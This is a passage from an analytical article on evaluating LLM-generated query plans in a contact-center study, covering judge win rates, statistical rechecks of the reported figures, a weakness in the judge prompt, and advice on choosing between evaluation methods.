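Nathan and colleagues also ran some of the plans and compared the final answers from three systems that used the same underlying tools. The first was Observe.AI's existing software, which answers questions without a written plan. The second ran the human-verified reference plans, and the third ran plans written by a language model. For each question, an LLM judge picked the best answer or declared a tie, so the systems' percentages can add up to more than 100.

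| System | Wins on generated questions | Wins on production questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human plans | 58.7% | Not tested |
| No plan | 42.75% | 50.94% |
| Model plans | 33.33% | 66.04% |

The most informative comparison is between human plans and model plans, because only the plan changes. The paper says it used 200 questions, but its published percentages fit 138. On 58 of those 138, the human plan's answer was among the winners and the model plan's wasn't, while the reverse happened on 23. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance, so better plans seem to lead to answers that the judge prefers.

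The case for model plans over no plan is weaker. Model plans lost to no plan on the generated questions and beat it on the production questions. The production percentages fit a total of only 53 questions, not the stated 100. Model plans won outright on 23 of these and the system without a plan won on 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The production comparison also had no human plans, so both remaining systems could win more often, and the higher win rate for model plans doesn't mean their quality doubled.

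The judge that compares the answers has no correct answers to check against, so its prompt instructs it not to focus on whether counts, percentages and average scores are right. In the prompt's example, one answer gives the share of calls escalated to a supervisor as 12.3% and another gives it as 0.11%. The prompt describes the first as "complete and accurate" and lists irrelevant material as the second's only flaw. This is a serious limitation, because a faulty plan that produced a wrong number could win if its answer was complete and concise.

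The researchers say their results support a positive correlation between plan quality and answer quality. But the test compares groups of plans, and the human plans score higher partly by definition, because the evaluators use them as references. It doesn't show that a model-written plan with a total score of 85 gives a better answer than one with 75, or that a "Very Good" plan gives a better answer than an "Acceptable" one.

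Results for groups are often a poor guide to individual cases. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), LLM judges largely preserved the order of search systems even though their verdicts on individual documents often differed from people's. To validate the plan scores, the researchers would need to compare each model-written plan's total and label with the result of running the plan. That would also show which of the two methods better predicts good answers.

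### Choosing a method

Separate evaluators are clearly better for diagnosis. From the metric scores, a developer can tell whether to rewrite the tool descriptions or fix the placeholders, which a label of "Acceptable" doesn't reveal. The explanations that come with the scores can also point to the step at fault. The total isn't needed for diagnosis and can hide the problem, as plan X's 90 points did.

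The overall judge is better suited to triage on questions that already have reference plans, and it takes one call per plan instead of seven. For example, a team could run it after every change to the planning prompt and send plans with low labels to a reviewer. Some of these will be good plans that differ from the reference, so the reviewer should check them before any are discarded. Reviewers should also sample the top tier, because Sonnet 4 overrated four or five plans.

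Live questions have no reference plan, so a developer triaging them can use only checks in code and the dependency and format evaluators, which remain reliable without one.

Comparing planning models is harder, but scoring many small criteria may make a ranking less dependent on the choice of judge. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 16 chatbots on 1,000 Portuguese conversations. When the judges gave each answer one overall score, only seven chatbots received the same rank from at least two judges. With about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation, that number rose to 14, and it reached all 16 after the researchers removed criteria that seemed unhelpful or unreliable. However, they chose which criteria to remove partly from the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots.

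The judge answered all the criteria for a conversation in one call, so the gain came from asking narrower questions rather than from making separate calls. The contact-center study offers less support for this idea. The rankings by Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.60 for the metric total and 0.52 for the overall judge's scores, a difference too small to mean much with only 14 models.

A developer choosing a planner should therefore run both methods and look at the metric scores wherever the rankings conflict. Some faults matter less than their weight suggests. If code can repair malformed placeholders before a plan runs, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better choice than its total score suggests, because it loses more points on format than on any other metric. Poor alignment is harder to repair because someone has to work out which tool the step needed. If two models are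 still close, running their plans on the same questions and checking the figures in the answers is more informative than adjusting the weights.
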